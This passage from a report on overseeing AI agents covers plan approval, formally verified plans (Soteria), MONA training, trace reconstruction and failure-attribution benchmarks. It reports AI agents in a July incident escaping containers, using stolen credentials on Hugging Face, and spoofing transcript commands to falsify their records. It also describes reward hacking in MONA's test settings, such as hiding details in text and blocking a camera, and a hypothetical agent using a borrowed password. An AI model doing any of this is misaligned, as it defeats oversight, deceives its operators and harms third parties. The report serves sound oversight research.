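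New sub-goals are harder still, because a plan that the cloud team accepts at nine o'clock can't include a sub-goal that the agent forms at ten, after an error message. In Magentic-UI, a coordinating agent checks at every round whether the plan still works. If it doesn't, the agent writes a new one and asks the user to accept it. This catches a new sub-goal only if the model treats it as a change of plan. The cloud agent could treat "use the password from the configuration file" as one way of carrying out "list idle machines", which the team has already accepted.

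Magentic-UI therefore checks actions as well as plans. Its developers gave each type of action one of three labels:

- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file. The user has to approve the action.
- Never irreversible, such as scrolling a page. The action runs at once.
- Possibly irreversible, such as clicking a button. A language model decides whether the user has to approve it.

Tomašev and colleagues also recommend tighter control over tasks that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or sending an e-mail to someone outside the company. Labelling these tasks shows an operator the last points at which stopping the agent will help. But an action can exceed the agent's authority without being irreversible. Reading a stored password changes nothing on the machine, so a check for irreversible actions would allow it. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that agents learn to recognise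 when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to take back to a person. That would help with passwords, but it relies on the judgement of the agent that the team is trying to supervise.

### Approval fatigue

Each extra check gives the operator another request to read. Half of the people who tried Magentic-UI thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, though they wanted to approve payments. Three thought it excessive to have to approve a new plan just after they had requested the change. Two others preferred too many requests to too few.

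People approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience with agents. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.

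That may be a sensible way to use a reliable agent, but it works only if the user notices a problem before the harmful action. This gets harder as people leave several agents running in the background. The figures also don't measure whether users interrupted at the right moments or missed the cases that mattered.

A team can catch more harmful requests if software approves the routine ones, even if the software makes some mistakes. Suppose the cloud agent makes 60 requests a day, one of them harmful, and the tired team reads only one in ten carefully. If the team recognises harm whenever it reads carefully, it has a 10 per cent chance of catching the harmful request. Now suppose software approves the routine requests and passes six to the team, which reads them all carefully. If the software wrongly approves a harmful request 20 per cent of the time, the team's chance of catching it rises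 to 80 per cent.

The team can also approve sub-goals instead of commands. Approving "Get read-only access to eleven accounts for one day" is a single decision about what the agent is trying to achieve, while carrying it out may take hundreds of commands that each look routine. This only works if something else enforces the limits in the sub-goal, because the team will no longer be looking at the commands.

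### Plans in a language that a computer can check

In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) give much of this work to software. They start with a company's written policy, such as an airline's rules on cancellations. A language model turns this policy into formal rules, which people then check and correct. Each tool also gets a contract with a precondition that must hold before the agent uses the tool and a postcondition that the tool guarantees afterwards.

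Standard procedures become sub-plans with contracts of their own. If a customer writes "cancel my reservation and refund me", the planner joins a ready-made sub-plan for cancelling to another for refunding. The cancelling sub-plan's contract requires a valid reservation number and guarantees that the reservation is either cancelled or, if the rules forbid this, unchanged. The planner can rely on this contract without working through the steps, just as a programmer can use a function without reading its code.

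One of the airline's rules is that an agent must confirm that the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip before cancelling it. In simplified notation, the rule is

for every cancellation c there is a check c′ such that c′ ≺ c, id(c′) = id(c) and result(c′) = true.

The sign ≺ means "comes before". The other two conditions require that the check concerned the same reservation and confirmed that no flight had been flown. Another rule requires the refund amount to come from the reservation record, so that the agent can't make up a figure.

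Soteria handles a plan to cancel as follows:

1. The language model writes a plan that looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if this was within 24 hours.
2. Dafny, a program that proves properties of software, examines every path through the plan.
3. It finds a path on which the agent cancels without checking for flown flights, and rejects the plan.
4. The language model receives a description of the error and repairs the plan. It can try up to eight times.
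5. When the plan passes, the agent starts to call tools. If no version passes in full, the agent works from the best partly verified one, with warnings about the rules that remain unproved.

Dafny also checks that each tool call meets its precondition and that at least one condition is true at every branch, so the plan can't get stuck. The conditions "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" cover all cases. If the model wrote "less than 24 hours" for the first condition, a booking exactly 24 hours old would leave the agent with no permitted step, and Dafny would reject the plan.

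An operator can learn more from a plan like this than from an ordinary list. The agent's position in the plan shows its current sub-goal, the postcondition defines when that sub-goal is complete, and the plan above it shows which request it serves. The branches show what could happen next. Safe stopping points need more thought. A Soteria plan contains states in which the agent halts because the rules forbid it to go on, but an operator may want to stop it at any moment. If the operator stops the agent between cancelling the flight and issuing the refund, the customer has neither a ticket nor the money. Each contract is sound on its own, so somebody has to mark the point between them as a bad place to stop.

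### Soteria's results and limits

He, Desai and colleagues tried Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks in airline service, online retail and office-style computer work. No run with Soteria broke a rule. The other safeguards they tested kept at most 93 per cent of the tasks in any group free of violations. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, completed 88 per cent of the airline tasks without a violation under Soteria, compared with 56 per cent under the best alternative.

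Soteria's perfect score comes mainly from a monitor that checks every tool call before it runs and blocks any that would break a rule. When the researchers switched the monitor off in the airline tests, agents with verified plans kept all the rules in only 56 to 80 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the form of the plan. With unverified plans, the figures were 54 and 74 per cent for the two models tested, so verification alone added just a few points. An agent with a verified plan can still break rules because it can depart from the plan, and some plans pass verification only in part. Soteria has a stricter mode that allows only the steps in the plan, which the researchers recommend for high-stakes work.

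The plans are still useful alongside the monitor. A monitor that only blocks bad calls can leave an agent stuck halfway through a job, while a plan gives it another permitted route. A plan can also include steps that are required later. For example, one rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A check made when the agent writes the file cannot establish that it will read the file back, but a verifier can confirm that every path through the plan includes that step.

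"No violations" means no violations of the rules that people wrote down. The monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used for scoring, so a high score was expected. While auditing their results, the researchers found that they had encoded some rules wrongly and left out others, and they corrected these errors. A company that relied on its first draft would not have found them. Writing and checking the rules took a few hours for each of the three areas and produced between 24 and 41 formulas, but airline and shop policies are unusually clear. A rule such as "Don't disturb any service" would be much harder to turn into a formula.

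Formal rules can still cover some sub-goals that nobody foresaw. The cloud team could require every password the agent uses to come from the tool for requesting access, just as a refund must come from the reservation record. This rule would block a borrowed password whatever the agent wanted it for, but not a harmful sub-goal pursued with properly issued passwords.

Planning also costs money and can reduce the amount of work finished. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about $0.80 under Soteria and $0.32 without safeguards, partly because the system writes a new plan after each message from the customer. On the office-style tasks, Opus finished 30.2 per cent of the work without safeguards and 18.6 per cent with Soteria. Most of the extra successes involved broken rules, and excluding rule-breaking successes lowers the figure without safeguards to 11.6 per cent. A company that cared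 only about finished work would still see a trade-off, although He, Desai and colleagues conclude that there need not be one between safety and usefulness.

### Do stronger models need to plan first?

A strong model may already plan well enough in its own way, so a compulsory planning step may only slow it down. Ding and colleagues tested a form of this in their study of delegation by requiring the main agent to consult a planning agent before starting work. The main agent then used sub-agents in 61 per cent of the tasks that didn't need them, compared with 9 per cent when it could decide for itself whether to plan. On the tasks where it delegated, its successful runs cost about 2.4 times as much as a single agent's, and it succeeded slightly less often.

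They tried compulsory planning on only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the result can't show that stronger models gain less from it. Two leading closed models did worse when they could delegate, which hints that they might, but planning was optional in those runs. The Soteria results suggest the opposite. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 32 percentage points over the best alternative on airline tasks and 44 on retail tasks, while the much smaller GPT-5.4-mini gained 10 and 15. Soteria's rules and monitor also contributed to these gains, so the figures don't measure the value of planning alone.

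Even if planning steps stop improving an agent's work, operators will still want them for oversight. Operators would then have to pay for plans as a company pays for an audit, without expecting the agent to do better. They could limit the expense by requiring a plan only before the agent makes a change it can't undo or seeks access it doesn't have.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

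Developers can also try to make legible work a habit of the model. The best-known attempt is a training game that Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). It uses school mathematics problems with known answers and three roles:

- A helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
- A sneaky prover earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
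- The verifier, a much smaller model, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

The researchers train the models in rounds. The sneaky prover finds errors that the verifier overlooks, the verifier learns to catch them, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that the improved verifier can still follow. Without the sneaky prover, the other two could settle on a style that merely looks convincing.

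The effect carried over to people, although the game had used only a small model to check solutions. As training went on, people with little time to check became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's, so the same training also produced a model better at misleading them. When the researchers instead rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check.

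The legible solutions were also less often correct, because training for legibility improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax". For example, if training for correctness raised a model's accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent, the legible version would reach about 70. One way to reduce this loss would be to train one model only to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions for the verifier. But the rewritten solution might then be a clear argument for the answer that leaves out how the first model found it.

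The game requires problems with known answers, because the provers' rewards depend on which solutions are correct, and most of an agent's plans have no known answer. The game also trains a model to make each step easy to verify, which is only part of what an operator needs. The cloud team might be able to confirm that every command in a plan would work and still not know what the access was for, or when it would be too late to stop the agent.

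### Approving steps before their results are known

*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, deals more directly with aims that an overseer can't see. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that follow it, a step that makes no sense to anybody at the time becomes more likely if it pays off later. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of the step itself, so that an action at step t earns

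rₜ + A(sₜ, aₜ),

where rₜ is the immediate reward and A is a score for how useful the action aₜ looks in the situation sₜ. The overseer may think far ahead in giving this score, but doesn't adjust it after seeing the outcome.

Suppose the cloud agent can use a borrowed password, which leads to savings worth 10, or ask for access, which leads to savings worth 6. Ordinary training favours using the password. Under MONA, the later savings don't count towards the reward for either step. If the overseer scores opening the password file at 0 and asking for access at 5, training favours asking. MONA also gives a puzzling step no extra credit for a good result twenty steps later, so training doesn't reinforce long plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

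Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings:

- A model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward if the program passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass.
- A model prepared information about loan applicants and then decided on the loans. Under ordinary training, it learned to pass itself details that it was not supposed to use, hidden in the text.
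- In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Under ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in more boxes for extra reward.

MONA prevented the unwanted strategy in each case without the researchers having to detect it first, but the environments were small and designed to contain a known form of cheating. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls gives the overseer many more steps to score, and a person couldn't score them all attentively, just as they couldn't attentively approve every command. In practice, other models would have to supply most of the scores, and any blind spots they had would affect the training.

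Performance can suffer under MONA because the agent learns only strategies whose steps look good to the overseer in advance. Suppose the cloud agent could save twice as much by shutting down a machine that looks busy, for a reason nobody on the team has noticed. In ordinary training, the agent could discover this by trial and error, but under MONA the step keeps its low score however well it turns out. Some of the long plans that the agent doesn't learn under MONA would have been harmless and better than anything the overseer had in mind.

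MONA also doesn't give the operator a plan to read. It makes training less likely to teach an agent sub-goals whose purpose an overseer can't see, which should make the agent's reasons easier to infer. It doesn't prevent sub-goals that the model picks up from human text or forms in response to a new situation, and an action that is harmful by itself can still earn a reward if the overseer misjudges it. The cloud team would still need to limit what the agent can do with a password it finds.

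## Reconstructing a plan from the records

Checks made before an agent acts won't catch everything, so operators will sometimes have to work out afterwards what their agents were doing. Suppose the infrastructure team finds on Monday that both copies of a backup disappeared over the weekend, while sub-agents were working in all twelve cloud accounts. The team has to find out whether this was an accident or part of a plan that some of the agents may still be following.

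### What the record has to contain

For each step that an agent took, the team needs to know:

- who started the agent, and with what instructions;
- which message or result led to the step;
- what the agent had read by then;
- when the step happened.

If the team doesn't know who started an agent, it may halt that agent and miss others working on the same job. If it doesn't know which message led to a deletion, it can't tell whether a message ordered the deletion or just happened to come before it. The record of what an agent had read is probably the easiest of these to lose. The agent in account 7 read the shared file of notes on Saturday, and the file may have changed by Monday.

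The harness can avoid this by storing everything it puts into the model's prompt. A message can affect what the model writes only after it enters the prompt, so this record would include messages that arrived through channels nobody knew about. Each prompt mostly repeats the previous one, so the harness can store just the additions and note each point where compaction removed something.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for records of this kind. It considers agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring, and discusses their implications for privacy. An identifier is most useful if the agent can't choose it. Agents on the July message board named themselves, and Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether a name always referred to the same agent. They became confident only on their third visit to OpenAI, when they had enough transcripts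 to trace nearly any message to its writer.

Engineers already use linked records, called traces, to debug ordinary software. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes tools such as Phoenix, which builds on an open standard called OpenTelemetry. A trace consists of spans, each covering one operation, such as a model query or a tool call. Each span has its own number, start and end times, and the number of the span that started it. The tool can therefore draw the whole job as a tree, which an engineer can open branch by branch.

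A tree like this shows who started each agent, but it can miss messages between agents. In the cloud case, the coordinator started the agents in accounts 3 and 9, so their spans appear side by side. The tree doesn't connect a deletion in account 3 with the rule that the agent in account 9 proposed in the shared notes. To show that connection, the record must also link each message to every agent that read it.

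### Tracing four messages

Wijk and colleagues quote enough messages from the July incident to show how such a trace works. The four below link a request for help to a project for falsifying the records of agents' own actions. The successor is the agent that took over the research of PHASEONE10841, which had started the message board.

| Time (UTC) | Message | Evidence that it followed from the one before |
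|---|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | PHASEONE10841 asks any reader for ideas about a task that seems impossible | |
| 9 July, 08:29 | The successor asks PHASEONE10841 for its notes | It names PHASEONE10841 and mentions that they have the same task |
| 9 July, that morning | PHASEONE10841 offers its notes and warns that the scorer is "strict causal" | It names the successor, and PHASEONE10841's reasoning mentions the request |
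| 9 July, 10:21 | The successor assigns agent 51757 part of the project | The successor had read the notes and reasoned about them |

An investigator would build this trace backwards from the assignment. She would find the transcript of the agent that wrote it, list what the agent had read before writing it, and look for an earlier message that the assignment reused or responded to. She would then repeat this for each earlier message until nothing before it explained what she had found. Sorting the board by time would not have been enough, because 76 agents posted 1,953 messages in the six hours after the request for help, and the successor had still not arrived by then.

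The warning about the scorer explains the purpose of the assignment. The agents believed the scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they wanted to make their records look as if they had obtained it properly. Without the warning, the assignment looks like an attempt to break into OpenAI's systems for its own sake.

The connection between the notes and the assignment is the weakest in the trace. Wijk and colleagues don't know whether the successor learned how to get out of its container (the closed environment it ran in) from the notes or already knew. Rerunning the agent from the same point without the notes would be one way to find out, but they couldn't do this with the internal model that ran most of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

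### Benchmarks for finding the step at fault

Researchers have tested how well models can do a simpler version of this job, in which they read the log of a failed run and identify the agent and step responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the step at fault by asking what would have happened without the mistake. A mistake is decisive if

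Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

where τ is the original run, τ′ is the run with that step corrected and later steps adjusted to match, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If several mistakes meet the condition, the earliest one counts.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 of the runs come from program-generated systems, one from each, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, which people designed by hand. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run, though the generated systems never took more than ten steps. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their initial labels.

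In 2025, Zhang and colleagues' best method for naming the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and their best for naming the step was right 14.2 per cent of the time. Both used GPT-4o. On the generated systems, when the model was not given the correct answer to the original task, all three methods were worse at naming the step than random guessing, which was right 19 per cent of the time. On Magentic-One's longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, the three methods almost never named the right step.

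Models have improved a great deal since then. When Bakish and colleagues gave models the whole log and asked for an answer, Claude Opus 5 named the right step in 46.4 per cent of the generated runs, compared with 13.5 per cent for GPT-4o. Their full system gives models a better-organised record. One agent turns the log into a graph whose links describe what each stage of the work took from an earlier one. Another agent starts from a suspicious stage and follows the links backwards, shifting the blame to an earlier stage only if the original log confirms that the error came from there.

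| What the model worked from | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 46.4 | 20.6 | 19.8 |
| Log with each agent's consecutive steps grouped | 48.8 | 48.4 | 45.2 |
| Graph that an agent explores | 55.2 | 54.0 | 53.2 |

The figures are the percentage of generated runs in which the model named the right step. Grouping the steps added no new evidence, but it more than doubled the scores of the two weaker models. A company that can't afford to have the strongest model read its logs may therefore gain almost as much by organising the logs better.

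The score of 55.2 per cent was the best reported as of August 2026, but it was only 3.6 points above the previous best, a difference of four or five runs. Bakish and colleagues treat differences of up to four runs as sampling noise. They also report that their system came within three steps of the right step 84 per cent of the time, but in a run of at most ten steps, a margin of three steps either way can cover seven of them. On Magentic-One's runs, which are more like the work of real agents, the system identified the right step 29.3 per cent of the time, the same as two earlier methods.

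It's also doubtful whether every failure has one right answer. The annotators for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) labelled every step separately, because experts can reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure if they have different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. Who&When also leaves out what each agent had read. Bakish and colleagues say *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) supplies these inputs and the tool logs, and they expect this information would help a system like theirs.

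A model could get a perfect score on these tests and still be unable to recover a plan. In Who&When, only one agent acts at a time, so nobody has to work out which of several simultaneous actions influenced the others. A decisive mistake is also defined only for runs that fail. If the cloud agent cuts the bill by a fifth with a borrowed password, Z is 0 and the run contains no decisive mistake.

### Six days with the July records

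Wijk and colleagues had a much larger job. They spent six days on the records of the July incident, over three visits to OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They began with about 80 transcripts and ended with about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long. They also had 1.2 million entries from the message board, mostly fragments of files.

Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, often by managing nested trees of sub-agents. The work used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators accepted no payment.

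Much of the analysis came from twelve sweeps, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to warn people. In each, the model went through every transcript one context window at a time, listed the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote a report. For three of the sweeps, including one on how the agents organised themselves into teams, the investigators did not have time to read much of the final analysis.

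To find out how much was missing from their data, the investigators sampled messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of the sampled messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the AI analysts found the writers of only three. OpenAI later found the writers of six with a more detailed search, so the analysts had missed half of those that could be found. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It invited them back and gave them every transcript that a simple search for the board's address had found.

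On the third visit, they sampled 100 messages. The analysts traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them, and six more to an agent but not to an action. They could not trace the last one. If the transcripts had covered the writers of only 95 per cent of the messages, a sample of 100 would have included at most one message from a missing writer about 4 per cent of the time. The investigators therefore had good reason to think that they had transcripts for nearly all the agents that wrote on the board. The test could not detect a missing agent that only read messages. It also did not cover other channels or check whether the analysts had understood the evidence.

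OpenAI had also given only approximate start and end times for each transcript, so the investigators had to estimate when each action happened. They found points where an agent had seen the time, for instance in a website's reply, and estimated the times of the actions in between. They tested this method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied 20 true times, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. The estimates are accurate enough to put most of the incident in order, but not to show which of two messages sent seconds apart came first.

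Some of the records were false because agents found a way to show one command in the transcript while running another. In one test, the command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" and no pause. The analysts found falsified results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. Every case they saw was a small, obvious test, but they can't rule out subtler ones. Agents also edited logs inside their own containers, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. Operators should likewise keep the main record where their agents can't write to it.

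With nearly complete data, the investigators could trace most messages to whoever wrote them, follow how work passed from agent to agent, and tell roughly when each project grew or faded. They did not learn which ways of cheating the agents used in the answers they submitted. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

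### When the analyst is the same kind of system

Some of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were relying on a model to explain an attack that copies of it had taken part in. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. They also worried that reading so many transcripts about agents cooperating might make the analysts more inclined to cooperate with the agents they were studying.

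Wijk and colleagues found errors in the investigation. One analyst left out a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for falsified records missed the ones that PHASEONE10841 had produced. Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

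The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as temporary diagnostics. The analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

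Using a model from another developer might help. Suppose two analysts each overlook a given fact 30 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it only 9 per cent of the time, but if they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 30 per cent. Bakish and colleagues tried their full system with models from three developers, and each named the right step in 53 to 55 per cent of the generated runs. Before combining the models, an operator would need to know whether they failed on the same runs, which the similar scores don't show. A developer may also refuse to let a competitor's model read its agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only thirty verbatim passages of its agents' reasoning.

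People can read a random sample of the transcripts themselves. If a fraction f of all transcripts contains some behaviour, the chance of finding it at least once in n transcripts is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

About 7 per cent of transcripts contain falsified records, so a sample of 30 would include at least one case 89 per cent of the time. But only one agent in 1,300 found the credentials that made it possible to get into Hugging Face, and a sample of 30 would include its transcript just 2 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to find common habits, but it will usually miss a rare action that changes the course of events. It is also slow, since a person would take about 100 hours to read a single transcript of two million tokens.

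People could use those hours better if the analysts gave them claims that are quick to check. For example, an analyst who traces a message to its writer can point to one tool call, and anyone can see whether it contains the message's text. A claim that an agent joined the attack mainly to learn about the scorer is much harder to check, because a person would have to read and interpret a lot of the surrounding transcript. Investigators could ask for specific passages first and draw more of the conclusions themselves.

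Network logs, which list the machines that connected to one another and when, don't depend on a model's judgement. Records from the other side of a connection are especially useful because the agents' operator doesn't control them. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. But a network log doesn't show why a machine made a connection, and it may not show the real destination. The agents sent much of their traffic through a sandbox that another company had rented, so a log of OpenAI's outgoing connections would often have listed the sandbox instead of Hugging Face.

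### Cost and delay

The July analysis cost $400,000 for 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that rate, the infrastructure team would pay about $3,700 to have all twelve of the cloud agents' transcripts analysed, though these would probably be much shorter. More careful methods also used more tokens on the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues' most accurate method for finding the step at fault in Magentic-One's runs used about 149,000 tokens per run, nearly nine times as many as the method that used the fewest, and was still right only 12 per cent of the time.

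Wijk and colleagues published their account on 26 August, 44 days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. A reconstruction that takes this long can help a company change its safeguards or training, but it can't help an operator stop the plan. To do that, the operator needs a tool that runs while the agents work.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that storing and processing every reasoning step and tool call would be impractical for a company such as a bank. They recommend monitoring high-risk agents closely and others lightly. They give the example of a safety filter at Anthropic that at first added 23 per cent to the cost of running a model. Anthropic cut this to about 1 per cent by running a cheap check on all traffic and the expensive analysis only on the small part that looked risky.

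Keeping only suspicious records works for catching dangerous actions but can destroy the evidence of a plan. PHASEONE10841's request for help would probably have looked harmless, so the start of the chain would have been lost. Random sampling can also lose parts of a plan. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network monitoring, where engineers may record only one packet of data in a thousand. A transfer of 5,000 packets would still appear in such a log more than 99 per cent of the time. But a company that kept one message in ten at random would have a one in 10,000 chance of keeping all four messages in the July trace. If it kept complete transcripts for one agent in ten, it would have a one in 100 chance of keeping the transcripts of both agents that wrote those messages.

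A company could instead record which agent wrote each message, which agents read it and when, but keep only some of the content. These records take up very little space compared with the prompts. Full prompts can also contain customers' personal data, which is a reason to delete them sooner. Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to agree on a common format for agents' traces, with rules about who may read them and how long companies keep them.

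Without such an agreement, the links will often stop at the edge of a company. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those in which one organisation governs every agent, those that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The infrastructure team can require complete records from its own twelve agents. But if one of them asks a storage supplier's agent to delete some old files, the team's record will contain the request and the reply, and the team will need the supplier's help to find out what the supplier's agent did in between.

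## Whether people can check plans they could not have made

Even complete records from every company involved would not help the infrastructure team much if nobody on it could judge the plan they contained. That could happen if an agent plans better than its operators can. The pessimistic view of this problem is an argument with three premises:

1. The most useful plans will be ones that people could not have produced.
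2. People cannot evaluate what they could not have produced.
3. A plan that nobody can evaluate is not legible in the sense that matters.

If all three are true, the plans that help people most will also be the ones they can't oversee.

### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

People could have made many of the plans that agents make today. A competent administrator with a free month could have worked out how to cut the cloud bill, so the agent mainly saves the company a month of work. But plans that people could not have made are not new, since chess programs have played better than any person for decades.

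The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for what people can still know about such a player. The term is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him nobody could write the story of a human with greatly amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making the same moves, so its programmers, who were much weaker players, couldn't predict them. But they knew it would try to win, and they could be more confident about the result than about any single move.

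An observer can be confident that Deep Blue will win without knowing which moves it will make. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and she gives each a probability of 5 per cent. A second player, RandomBlue, picks every move at random, using the probabilities she would give for Deep Blue. She makes the same forecast of the next move for both players, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she has probably missed a good reason for it, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

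The observer can predict the result because she knows that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it. The infrastructure team may know only that its agent is good at what it does. If the agent takes a step that nobody on the team understands, it may have found a better way to save money, or it may be pursuing something else. The agent's ability makes a simple mistake less likely, but the team can't infer from that ability which aim the step serves.

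So the first premise is already true of some plans and will probably be true of more. This is less of a problem than it seems, because people who know a system's aim can often foresee a plan's outcome even if they could not have made the plan themselves.

### Checking can be easier than finding

The second premise is false as a general rule. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. No publicly known method can find those primes in a practical amount of time, but anyone given them could check them by multiplying. Similarly, the infrastructure team might never find the cheapest arrangement of 400 machines, but it could add up the price of an arrangement its agent proposed.

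These checks are easy because they don't require the insight needed to find the answer. The team has no comparable test for whether the new arrangement will disrupt a service. That may depend on how hundreds of programs behave on the last day of the month.

Mathematics is the best test of how far people can check work without insight. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, while experts typically need months or years to review a major result. At only one month per manuscript, one reviewer would need about 60 years to review them all.

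A computer can do much of the checking if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. In August, OpenAI released Lean proofs of ten other results. Quartz (2026) reports that they contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. Someone who trusts the software can accept such a proof without being able to follow any of it.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results in the October release have a Lean version. The rest depend on human readers for now. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

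A Lean proof can certify a result that nobody understands. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant by the original problem. Techno-Science points out that the software also can't determine whether the result is new or important. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families of results.

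Certifying a plan without understanding it is riskier than doing the same with a theorem, because carrying out a plan has side effects and a certificate covers only the harms that somebody thought to rule out, as with Soteria's rules.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

People may also learn to understand plans that they could not have made. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach new chess ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The ideas came from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without studying human games.

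AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations along the continuation it chose, z⁺, and along a worse one that it rejected, z⁻. They then looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Such a v stands for something that the chosen plan has more of than the rejected one. This resembles a probe, except that nobody has to name the concept beforehand.

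The researchers wanted ideas that were teachable and new. They first kept only those that an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't know but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because activations from human games could describe them as well as activations from AlphaZero's games, which left about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

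Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four of these ideas. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same ideas. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. One went from 0 to 5 out of 12, while another improved only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

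In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king, so the detour was useful even though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better game, whereas White would have been losing without the pawn move.

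The grandmasters had missed such plans but could appreciate them afterwards, and one called a solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". This counts against the second premise, although the study was small and had no comparison group of untaught players. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the lesson may merely have primed the players to look for strange moves. The selection of ideas also matters, because the filter had already removed those that another network could not learn easily.

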